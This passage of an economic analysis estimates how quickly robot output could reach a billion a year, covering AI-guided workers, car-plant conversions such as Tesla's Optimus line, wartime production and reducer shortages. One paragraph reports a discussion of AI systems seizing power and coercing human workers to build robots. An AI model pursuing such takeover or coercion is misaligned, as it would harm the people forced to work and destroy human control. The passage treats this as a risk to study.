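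Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for the third factor. Doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if the new workers have machines and materials. In an online discussion of the estimate, a commenter noted that metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already, as do most mines. Factories making finished goods may run about 100 hours a week, which leaves room for about two-thirds more hours. The commenter thought a tenfold rise in output of the same goods wasn't feasible, but that a tenfold rise in the value of output might be if the steel went into robots instead of cars.

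| Factor | Forethought's estimate | If the average only reaches the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 2 times |
| All three multiplied | 12 times, rounded to 10 | 4.8 times |

Multiplying the factors also risks double counting, because a firm's productivity already reflects the quality of its workers. Suppose the best firms are 3 times as productive as the average, partly because their staff are 1.4 times as good. Running an average firm as well as the best, with its existing staff, would then make it only 3/1.4 ≈ 2.14 times as productive. Multiplying that by 2 for better workers and 2 for more workers gives about 8.6 instead of 12.

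The gains from better workers and better management probably overlap, though nobody knows by how much. Naked Capitalism's *The Matching Between Workers And Jobs Explains Productivity Differentials Across Firms* (2022), a column by economists, reports that firms one standard deviation better at putting people in suitable jobs have 15.7% higher sales per employee. That gain could count as either better workers or better management, but AI can deliver it only once. Counting it once lowers the estimate from ten to 8.6, but the choice of how high to lift the average changes the estimate more.

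The estimate could also be too low outside rich countries. Another commenter argued that a company could hire unskilled workers cheaply in India and use AI to make them very productive. One of Forethought's authors accepted that the analysis fits the United States better, but replied that something other than workers' ability may limit output elsewhere. Shulman put the gain at 5 to 10 times if workers everywhere became as productive as those in rich countries. He called this estimate naive because it ignores the time needed to build tools for them.

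### Trials of AI guidance

Most of the good evidence on AI assistance comes from desk work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists consultants, web developers and customer-service agents among the groups studied in randomized trials. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a finding that AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14% on average and of novices by 34%. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without AI. AI helped everyone, but it helped people with less education the most.

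These results support the idea that AI brings weaker workers closer to the best ones. But the 34% gain is much less than the doubling Forethought assumes, and these workers needed information or wording, which a chatbot can supply directly.

The largest trial of physical work was less encouraging. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no training on the equipment. The main measure was how many finished three tasks in sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

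So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Before the trial, they had assumed that 40.4% would finish the sequence with AI and 18.8% without it. Their experts overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

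Participants had to decide for themselves when and what to ask, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so the study did not test AI direction. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold things. An AI watching through a head camera could spot a mistake that a novice wouldn't think to ask about, but it could still give wrong instructions. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, and novices would have difficulty noticing such errors.

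Trials in assembly are closer to what Forethought describes, but they are small. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) tested a wearable assistant that recognises objects and gives spoken guidance. Nine people assembled something about 2.5 times as fast with it, taking 219 seconds on average instead of 542. But one person who needed 93 seconds alone took 354 seconds with the assistant. If experienced workers react like that person, the assistant would slow them down while speeding up new staff.

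The timing of AI feedback also affects how well people work. *TanCRAFT* (2026) compared assembly with no feedback, warnings after a mistake, warnings when the system predicted a mistake, and continuous feedback. People made an average of 4.9 mistakes without feedback, 1.95 with late warnings and 0.9 with early ones. The share who succeeded was 45% without feedback, 50% with late warnings and 70% with early ones. Continuous feedback led to even fewer mistakes on average, but people took longer and found the work more demanding than with early warnings. Constant instruction through an earpiece might therefore be slower than occasional warnings.

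Instructions also work badly when people can't check them. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants assembled and operated household products from manuals that AI had rewritten, and got fewer than half the steps right. Sighted factory workers would do better, but they too sometimes work by feel, behind a panel or inside a machine.

The effects of practice and guidance are hard to separate in trials like these. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight employees of a research institute, none with assembly experience, did 70 trials with full, partial or no guidance in a shuffled order. Whatever they learned with guidance carried over to the trials without it. A factory would also care how much guidance helps after months on the job, when workers know most of what the AI would tell them.

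### Earlier robots, later full automation

A one-time gain can still shorten the lag. A tenfold rise in output equals 3.3 doublings, and a 4.8-fold rise equals 2.3. If robot production got the whole gain, the sixteen doublings needed for a billion robots a year would fall to about 13 or 14, saving two to three years if each doubling took a year. People could also start this work while robots still lack good hands or control, so the scale-up wouldn't have to wait for either. Forethought expects people to help make the early robots, which is one reason it estimates that the first doubling of robots will take a few years or less.

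The workers' cameras could also help with the shortage of training data for robots. If 100,000 people each wore one for 2,000 hours a year, the cameras would record 200 million hours of physical work annually. Brooks's objection would still apply, since video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing.

But workers directed by AI may also delay the last steps of automation. Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks assumes that the robot works around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour. The remaining tasks in a nearly automated factory might take only an hour a day. The table shows how long the same robot would take to pay for itself, ignoring repairs and assuming that it works as fast as a person.

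| Wage replaced | Robot busy 24 hours a day | Robot busy 1 hour a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | 18 weeks | 8 years |
| $30 an hour | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| $100 an hour | 2 weeks | 10 months |

If a robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes, buying one to do an hour's work a day is barely worthwhile when a human worker earns $30 an hour, and not worthwhile at $10. AI guidance could bring wages closer to $10 by letting employers hire untrained people. A factory owner might then keep a few guided workers for years after robots could do their jobs. That would delay fully automated manufacturing but would barely delay production of a billion robots a year.

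Forethought thinks wages for physical work might instead rise once AI does the thinking, although an influx of former office workers makes this less clear. If wages reached $100 an hour, even the robot that works one hour a day would pay for itself within a year. The table leaves out the cost of paying guided workers while they wait or travel between sites.

### How many people, and whether they would agree

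In their conversation, Cotra and Lee considered an extreme version of this stage, in which an AI runs a whole society and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he didn't think people would accept it, and hoped they wouldn't.

His doubt is strongest for a society run by AI. Paid work directed through an earpiece is a smaller step, since warehouse pickers and delivery drivers already take many of their instructions from software. Davidson and Hadshar say that higher productivity might come with less freedom, and that they are not claiming the change would be good. *From Automation to Augmentation* compares two hypothetical manufacturers that spend about the same on AI. One sends its workers instructions, and the other lets them question and overrule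 the AI, which learns from their corrections. The paper argues that the gains depend on this choice as much as on the technology. If so, a plant that uses people only to carry out instructions may get less than the tenfold estimate suggests, even if nobody quits.

Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how many people AI would still need. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, then explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, though he wasn't sure of the number. Besides mines like the one in Chile, he pointed to logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces, all work too spread out for a small group to cover.

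The number of workers needed matters to Cotra because of the risk that AI systems could seize power. If they needed only a few thousand people, they might get by with coerced and willing workers instead of waiting for fully automated manufacturing. If Lee is right, they would need the cooperation of tens of millions, and their reliance on people for the last few per cent of manual work would protect everyone else for much longer.

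## Converting car and electronics plants to make robots

Extra workers need machines to work with, and converting existing factories may be the quickest way to get them. Most authors focus on the car industry because it is huge and already assembles motors, batteries, sensors and metal frames into one product. Todd's estimate that production could reach about a billion robots a year in under five years starts with the weight of the cars the industry makes.

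The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg in total. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg, so the same weight would be about 1.7 billion robots. He then assumes, without giving a source, a "conversion efficiency" of 50%, meaning that a plant would make half as much weight in robots as it did in cars. The result is 0.84 billion robots a year, which he rounds to a billion.

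In his interview with Patel, Shulman bases his estimate of a billion robots on production of over 60 million cars a year. With Todd's weights, 60 million cars would make 1.1 billion robots if nothing were lost in the conversion, and about 560 million if half were lost. Shulman and Todd both reach a billion partly because Shulman starts with fewer cars and Todd discounts for conversion losses.

Both calculations estimate how much the industry could make after converting, not how long converting would take. Todd bases the speed of conversion on the Second World War.

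### Whether weight is the right measure

A robot has many more joints and motors per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram should take more machine time. In an online discussion of Todd's post, one commenter suggested doubling the processing for the whole robot, since a few small parts might take ten times as much. Todd agreed that a factor of two was reasonable and said he should have included it. That would cut his estimate from 0.84 billion to 0.42 billion. He didn't think this mattered much, because he was only aiming to be within a factor of ten and many robots will be lighter or simpler than humanoids.

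Other measures, such as the number of parts, change the answer by more than a factor of two. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus goes into production, but Musk cools expectations for humanoids"; 易, 2026). The usual figure for a car is about 30,000. If both counts include every screw, an industry handling as many parts as it does now would make about three robots for each car it gave up.

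Estimates based on floor space are much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory, could make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot, so a converted plant would make slightly fewer robots than it used to make cars.

Tesla is planning for a ratio close to Todd's. According to Digital Today, its first large Optimus line is replacing a Model S and Model X line that could make 100,000 cars a year. Tesla designed the new line to make a million robots a year, or ten for each car the old line could make.

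| Measure | Robots per car given up | Robots a year if all 90 million cars went |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's design for Fremont | 10 | 900 million |
| Weight, at 50% efficiency (Todd) | 9.4 | 840 million |
| Weight, with twice the processing | 4.7 | 420 million |
| Number of parts | 3 | 270 million |
| Floor space, as at RoboFab | 0.9 | 81 million |

The highest figure is more than three doublings above the lowest, a gap of over three years if output doubles every year. RoboFab's figure is probably too low for a mature industry. The plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and Denain and Rivière got their density by taking 60% of its target of 10,000. A line built for a million a year would presumably waste less space. But Tesla's figure is also a target, and the company hasn't published how many robots the line makes.

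Another commenter doubted the comparison with wartime factories, suggesting that the step from cars to combat aircraft in the 1940s might have been much smaller than the step from cars to advanced robots is today. Kokotajlo disagreed, replying that cars and humanoids both contain batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and seem to need similar precision. He also named a very expensive machine that cars need and humanoids don't, the gigapress, which casts large sections of a car's body in one piece.

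Tesla may be planning to use gigapresses to make its Optimus robots. *На заводе по выпуску роботов Tesla Optimus устанавливают гигантские прессы Giga Press* (2026), a Russian news report, describes photographs of the Optimus plant that Tesla is building in Texas. An investor who studied them concluded that workers are preparing foundations for four of these presses, though Tesla hasn't confirmed this. If the investor is right, Kokotajlo's gigapress example was wrong, but his conclusion is slightly stronger, since some car plants already have the presses.

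### Cars, lithium and suppliers

One objection is that people would still want cars, so if factories made fewer, car prices would rise and converting the remaining plants would become more expensive. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still give about half a billion robots a year, which would lengthen the lag by only one doubling time.

The first conversions are cheap because some lines are underused. Tesla had been selling about 30,000 Model S and Model X cars a year from a line that could build 100,000, so it gave up less than a third of the line's potential output. Mass production of the popular Model 3 and Model Y will continue at the plant, according to the City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026). A company would find it much harder to give up a line running at full capacity.

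Todd raised lithium as a possible limit. He had seen a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production, which looks too high. Todd puts Optimus's power use at 0.3 kW, so a 2 kWh battery would run it for over six hours. A billion of those batteries would hold 2 billion kWh, about what the world's battery makers produce in a year, according to Denain and Rivière. Lithium demand would rise tenfold only if each robot needed about 20 kWh, for example because its owner bought ten 2 kWh batteries.

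Converting car plants would also free some of that battery supply. An electric car with a 60 kWh battery uses as much battery capacity as thirty such robots. Doubling the world's battery output would still take years, but batteries look like a smaller obstacle than the original suggestion implied.

A reader of Todd's post raised an objection about suppliers that is harder to answer. He argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and a shortage anywhere can stop the line. He also thought that cars are simple and tolerant of error compared with a robot that has hundreds of moving joints, and that each robot would need time for testing and calibration. He expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years, but gave no data for that figure. A converted plant does need new suppliers, though,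 because makers of seats and windscreens can't simply switch to robot joints, and the precision gearboxes that robots need are already scarce.

### Electronics plants

Electronics makers have more experience than carmakers with small motors, sensors and circuit boards. Denain and Rivière count about 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025, most of them robot vacuums, and about 16 million drones. Jabil, an American company that manufactures electronics for other firms, agreed in 2025 to build Apollo, a humanoid designed by the start-up Apptronik.

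By weight, though, these plants produce very little. If a robot vacuum weighs 4 kg, all 33 million together weigh as much as 1.7 million humanoids, about 0.2% of Todd's figure for cars. Electronics plants would probably help more by making hands, sensors and control boards for robots that other manufacturers assemble.

### What car makers did in the Second World War

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled once a year on average. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and car makers switched their plants to engines, trucks, guns and aircraft parts.

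Much of the extra American military output in World War II came from new plants. Chrysler started building a tank factory outside Detroit in 1940, while it was still making cars. Ford started building its best-known wartime plant, the bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, on farmland in spring 1941. It finished the first complete bombers there in autumn 1942, and in 1944 the plant reached a rate of about one bomber an hour.

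Ford took about a year and a half to get the first bombers out and roughly as long again to reach full speed. It had made heavy steel dies, as it did for cars. These work best if the design stays fixed, but the army kept changing the aircraft. Many workers had to commute from Detroit, and a lot of them quit. An AI that could predict design changes or make cheaper tooling might have saved some of that time. Housing the workers would have been harder to speed up, though a plant staffed by robots wouldn't need housing.

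Willow Run is therefore weak evidence that car plants can be converted. It is better evidence that a car company can move its managers and methods to a new product within about three years, even if it has to put up a new building.

### Epoch AI's table of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which demand for a complex product jumped, and compared how fast output grew before and after. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled every year. The last two columns give their multipliers as doubling times.

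| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | No growth | 5 months |
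| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |

They conclude that in the most comparable cases the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range matches the fighters (2.8/1.25 ≈ 2.2) and the two tank cases. The factor was only 1.2 for drones, and it was 4.65 for rubber because production started from almost nothing. The range doesn't measure how much faster output doubled. Fighter output doubled more than four times as fast after the shock, although its yearly multiplier rose only by a factor of 2.2.

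They then apply the range to robots. Output of drones, wheeled robots and robot arms would double every 10 to 16 months, and output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months. Humanoid output now doubles every six months, which they think is anomalous, and they assume the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 a year. If a shock hits then, the range gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their lower estimate of 5 to 10 million allows for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts.

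By the same arithmetic, production would reach a billion robots a year about five to seven years after the shock. That is close to Todd's five years, but industry would have to sustain wartime growth for longer than the war lasted. With growth of 4.65 times a year, the fastest rate in the table, Kokotajlo's five-year scenario without superintelligence would take seven and a half years.

Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether these cases are optimistic or pessimistic guides to robot production. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more to their buyers than tanks were, so companies could raise more money and would try harder to remove each obstacle. But a wartime government can order whole industries to change products, and even then synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry. Drone production started in small workshops and passed 2 million a year without car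 plants, but a drone has few precision parts, so it's not clear that humanoid makers could copy this.

### How long a refit takes now

Denain and Rivière give a range of 6 to 10 months for modern refits of American car plants. The range includes Ford's plant in Louisville, where the company switched 3 million square feet from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière think refits matter most in Western countries, where a new factory usually takes two years or more, and offer less of an advantage in China. A switch to robots should take longer than Ford's refit, because Ford was still making cars afterwards, with many of the same suppliers.

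Tesla's Fremont plant in California is the first large test. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would end Model S and Model X production there to make room for building Optimus robots (Fortune, 2026). Tesla stopped taking custom orders at the end of March and finished regular production in early April, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). The last cars came off the line in early May.

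Tesla then took 46 days to dismantle its Model S/X line, as Noqta's *Tesla Tears Down Its Model S/X Line in 46 Days* (2026) reported in July. Musk had planned to start making robots by late July, or August at the latest. On 21 October, Tesla told shareholders that production had begun. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) quotes Tesla's claim that these were its first production-quality robots and that the process was suitable for a commercial product.

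The refit itself therefore took under six months from the last car to Tesla's announcement. That is slightly faster than the range for car plants, even though the refit finished around two months late. Tesla had an advantage because, according to InsideEVs, it was already running a pilot line for Optimus at Fremont. A car maker with no robot of its own would first have to develop or license one.

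Getting the line up to speed is taking much longer. Tesla lists it as being in "early ramp". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reported in September that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, but that their hands broke and suppliers couldn't keep up. His figure doesn't come from Tesla and may include robots from the pilot line. Even 300 a week would be about 16,000 a year, as many humanoids as were made worldwide in 2025 by Denain and Rivière's count.

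Musk told analysts in October that reaching 20,000 robots a week, roughly the line's design rate, would take at least a year and perhaps a little more, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) gives his target as the end of 2027. Growing from 300 a week in September 2026 to 20,000 by then would take six doublings in 15 months, or one every two and a half months. No industry in the wartime table grew that fast, although fast growth is easier for a single new line starting from almost nothing than for a whole industry.

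Musk also warned that output would grow slowly. 易 reports him saying that each robot has about 10,000 parts, so the rate depends on the weakest link in the supply chain. Tesla's managers named the hand as the hardest component because it needs custom gears and has to last. Infobae adds that Tesla calls Optimus its hardest product to scale up, since no supply chain for humanoids exists. This is close to what Todd's reader predicted, except for the 20 years.

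Tesla is also making robots some time before it has work for them. It plans to put the first 10,000 to 20,000 through an "Optimus Academy", where they practise tasks to produce training data. At 400 a week, building 10,000 would take about half a year. Tesla expects its first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. At the December shareholder meeting, Musk said he expected a useful robot to be made at scale in about the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. On the day of the meeting, *Tesla Aktie*, a German article for investors, noted that Tesla had still not said how many robots it had built.

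If Tesla meets its target, it will have taken just under two years to go from announcing the conversion to running the line at full rate, with the refit itself taking less than six months. Musk's dates have often slipped, so two years is better treated as a minimum. Todd's five years allows for such delays, but he needs about a thousand lines of this size, which would all draw on the same supply of hands and gearboxes. Kokotajlo's six months covers a refit about as long as Tesla's but leaves no time for a slow start afterwards.

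Tesla plans to build its second robot line in a new factory in Texas. The line would start in 2027 and eventually make 10 million robots a year, ten times as many as the converted line.

### Why Binder expects reuse to save only months

Binder's result looks incompatible with this. He modelled the American economy after full automation as 71 industries that buy from one another, and estimated how soon it could double its energy output. With every machine running around the clock and no construction delays, doubling took 2.4 years. He then added the option of scrapping existing buildings and equipment and reusing their materials, with some value lost each time. Even with unrealistically small losses, this shortened the doubling time by only a few months.

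He gives two reasons. Most of the $50 trillion of American buildings and equipment is used to make things people need, and he doesn't let living standards fall. Most of what the economy could spare is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for building factories. He also tried letting people put off buying durable goods such as cars, but this made almost no difference, because these goods are less than 2% of consumption.

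Todd counts robots, which a car plant can make with some new equipment, while Binder measures energy, and producing more of it requires power stations that take a great deal of steel, machinery and construction. In Binder's model, the machinery industry can double within months without converting any existing plants, so converting car plants speeds up an industry that wasn't limiting the economy's growth. He thinks a fast-growing economy doesn't need many robots compared with its other equipment, and his model doesn't reach hundreds of millions of robots until about year eight.

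Robots use energy, so the energy supply Binder estimates would eventually limit the number of robots Todd estimates. A robot running continuously at 0.3 kW uses about 2,600 kWh a year. If factories made a billion robots a year and each lasted three years, 3 billion would be in use, consuming about 8 trillion kWh a year. That is roughly a quarter of the electricity the world generates now, excluding what the mines, steelworks and factories where they worked would use. The world could therefore have a very large number of robots before its energy supply doubled, but it couldn't keep them all working.

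How much conversion shortens the lag depends on which milestone marks its end. Todd's figures imply that conversion saves about 12 years in reaching a billion robots a year, while in Binder's model it saves a few months in reaching the first doubling of energy output.

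## Building new robot factories and supplying their parts

Old car plants can provide only part of the production capacity robot makers need, and Tesla has chosen a new building for its largest robot line. Denain and Rivière also asked how quickly new plants could open after a surge in demand, and whether suppliers could provide them with enough parts.

### How many robots the world makes now

Their starting point is output in 2025 and the growth of the previous three years.

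| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because increasing production from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than increasing it from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight because makers have barely begun to invest in automated lines and cheaper supply chains. They find the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because companies buy those for inspection and security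 work.

Humanoid robot output kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 16,000 installations in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, or a doubling every seven months.

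Factories still buy few humanoid robots. In the first half of 2026, over 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. A Counterpoint analyst told IT之家 that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected more visible growth in the first half of 2027. The firm forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of installations in 2027 as a whole, roughly four times their combined share in the first half of 2026.

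Other firms' counts differ considerably. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while the research firm IDC (2026) counted over 18,000. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone had shipped more than 40,000. The firms may disagree about what counts as a humanoid. The difference hardly matters for the length of the lag, because a factor of two is one doubling, or about seven months at the current pace.

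The forecasts for 2030 matter more. IDC expects about 510,000 humanoids that year, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000. Growth from 54,000 in 2026 to either figure would mean doubling every 15 months, half the current pace. Installations of robot arms should keep growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics expects them to rise from 603,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, a rate at which they would take nearly ten years to double. These forecasts roughly describe growth if robots improve gradually and nothing shocks the market.

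### Building the plants

Denain and Rivière think that a company with unlimited money could build and equip a plant in China in 6 to 9 months, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months there and two years or more in most Western countries.

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, a Chinese plant or a refitted American car plant ordered that week could open in the second half of 2028. A new American plant would open around the end of 2029. The country with the best AI might therefore not make the most robots. Chinese companies already ship about 97% of the world's humanoids, according to both TechNode and 廖, although their totals differ widely.

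Building ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space at the output per square foot of Agility's RoboFab plant, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff, based on battery and car plants.

The staffing figure looks low. RoboFab plans 500 staff for 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect larger plants to need fewer workers per robot, but a sixfold reduction is a lot to assume. Even 800,000 is a small number for the world's manufacturers to hire, and since most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, companies could train people while building the plants.

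The floor space estimate is less certain. Tesla plans to make 10 million robots a year in one new Texas factory, while this estimate implies that the same output would take 20 factories of that size. Making a billion robots a year would take 2,000 such factories at RoboFab's output per unit of floor space, but only about 100 if Tesla achieves its plan.

### Reducers

Supplying the parts is harder. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a set of gears called a reducer sits between the motor and the joint to trade speed for force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with nearly 100 times the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The gears have to fit very closely, because a tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder joint can put a hand 60 cm away off by a millimetre.

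A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads, as in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave gears are compact enough for wrists. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. Their standard humanoid uses 6, so current output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducer output sets the same limit, with 2 million made a year and 4 in each robot. Raising the output of only one type would therefore not allow more humanoids to be built.

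They repeated this calculation for other parts, including torque sensors, which measure the force in a joint; encoders, which measure its angle; and several kinds of screw that turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. The last column shows 10 million divided by each ceiling.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present output | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
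| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are not in short supply, because other industries already use them in enormous numbers. The ceilings for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, since makers publish little about their output. But based on these ceilings, a company that solved the reducer shortage would probably soon face another.

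The reducer ceiling is probably too high in one respect, because it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, and industrial arms need them too. If each of the 603,000 arms installed in 2025 took two cycloidal reducers, 800,000 would be left, enough for 200,000 humanoids. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to reach about that rate by the end of 2027, before any jump in demand. Robot makers could switch to whichever type of reducer was easiest to get, but this wouldn't help much. Even if all types were interchangeable, 17 million reducers at 22 per robot would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids.

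The standard robot in these calculations is a cheap or mid-range model without very dexterous hands. Better hands would need more reducers, so the same supply of parts would build fewer robots. Denain and Rivière count about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand of Tesla's current Optimus. If much of the industry adopted similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers or more. In the worst case, where each of the 100 actuators in a robot's two hands needed its own strain wave gear, present output would supply about 107,000 robots instead of a million. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines might not be able to make them.

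Few companies make such hands in quantity. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, describes itself as a market leader and had made about 15,000 by October 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. That is enough for 7,500 two-handed robots. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot alone had built 20,000 robots by September. Many of today's humanoids must therefore have simpler hands or none.

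Denain and Rivière aren't sure that the shortage of robot hands will slow automation. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and better software has often made up for crude hardware. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, do some very precise tasks with simple grippers. If Binder and Brooks are right that factories can manage with such grippers, the shortage would mostly affect the last tasks to be automated.

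Reducer makers can expand, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. In a rush of demand, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Growing thirtyfold in the three years after such a rush began would mean doubling about every seven months. In 2026, Tesla's suppliers couldn't keep up with a few hundred robots a week, which makes the upper end look optimistic, though they had no industry-wide rush of orders to justify new plants.

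### What could be ready by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then combine these limits. After a jump in demand at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. The table adds the doubling time needed to reach each result from a starting rate of 200,000 humanoids a year.

| Humanoids a year by end of 2030 | Their judgement | Doubling time needed |
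|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 9 to 12 months |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer output grows fast and plants open on schedule | 6 to 8 months |
| Over 15 million | Needs unusual luck, and probably simple hands | Under 6 months |

The doubling times in the middle row are about as long as the fastest plants in China take to build. To keep up that pace, companies would have to order each wave of plants before the previous one opened, and build most of them in China or inside existing car plants. Western companies seem unlikely to do that unless AI shortens construction considerably.

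Growing from 10 million robots a year to a billion takes 6.6 more doublings, or three and a half years if the six-month pace holds, which means mid-2034. Growing from 1.5 million, at a doubling a year, takes until about 2040. Measured from the jump in demand, the lag would be between about 6 and 13 years. Todd's estimate of under five years starts at about the same event and is a little shorter than the fast end of this range.

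Simpler machines would arrive sooner. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030, and they think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable. The main shortage for drone makers would be propellers, which are far easier to make than reducers. If Binder is right that an automated economy would use few humanoids, the shortage of reducers may matter less. But robot arms also need reducers, and drones alone can't run a factory.

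### What the ranges leave out

These ranges include no gain from AI direction. If superintelligence made each doubling twice as fast, new plants in the middle row of the table would have to open every three or four months. Kokotajlo's one-year timeline, which goes from 200,000 robots a year to a billion in twelve months, would require a doubling every month, and suppliers would have to double their own output a few weeks before each one.

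The study also leaves out robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière think these would eventually make a large difference, but only after the first waves of production. They expect capable humanoids to speed up construction, make components and produce training data. Some makers want to start earlier. Counterpoint Research reports that Tesla and Figure AI both plan to use robots on their production lines.

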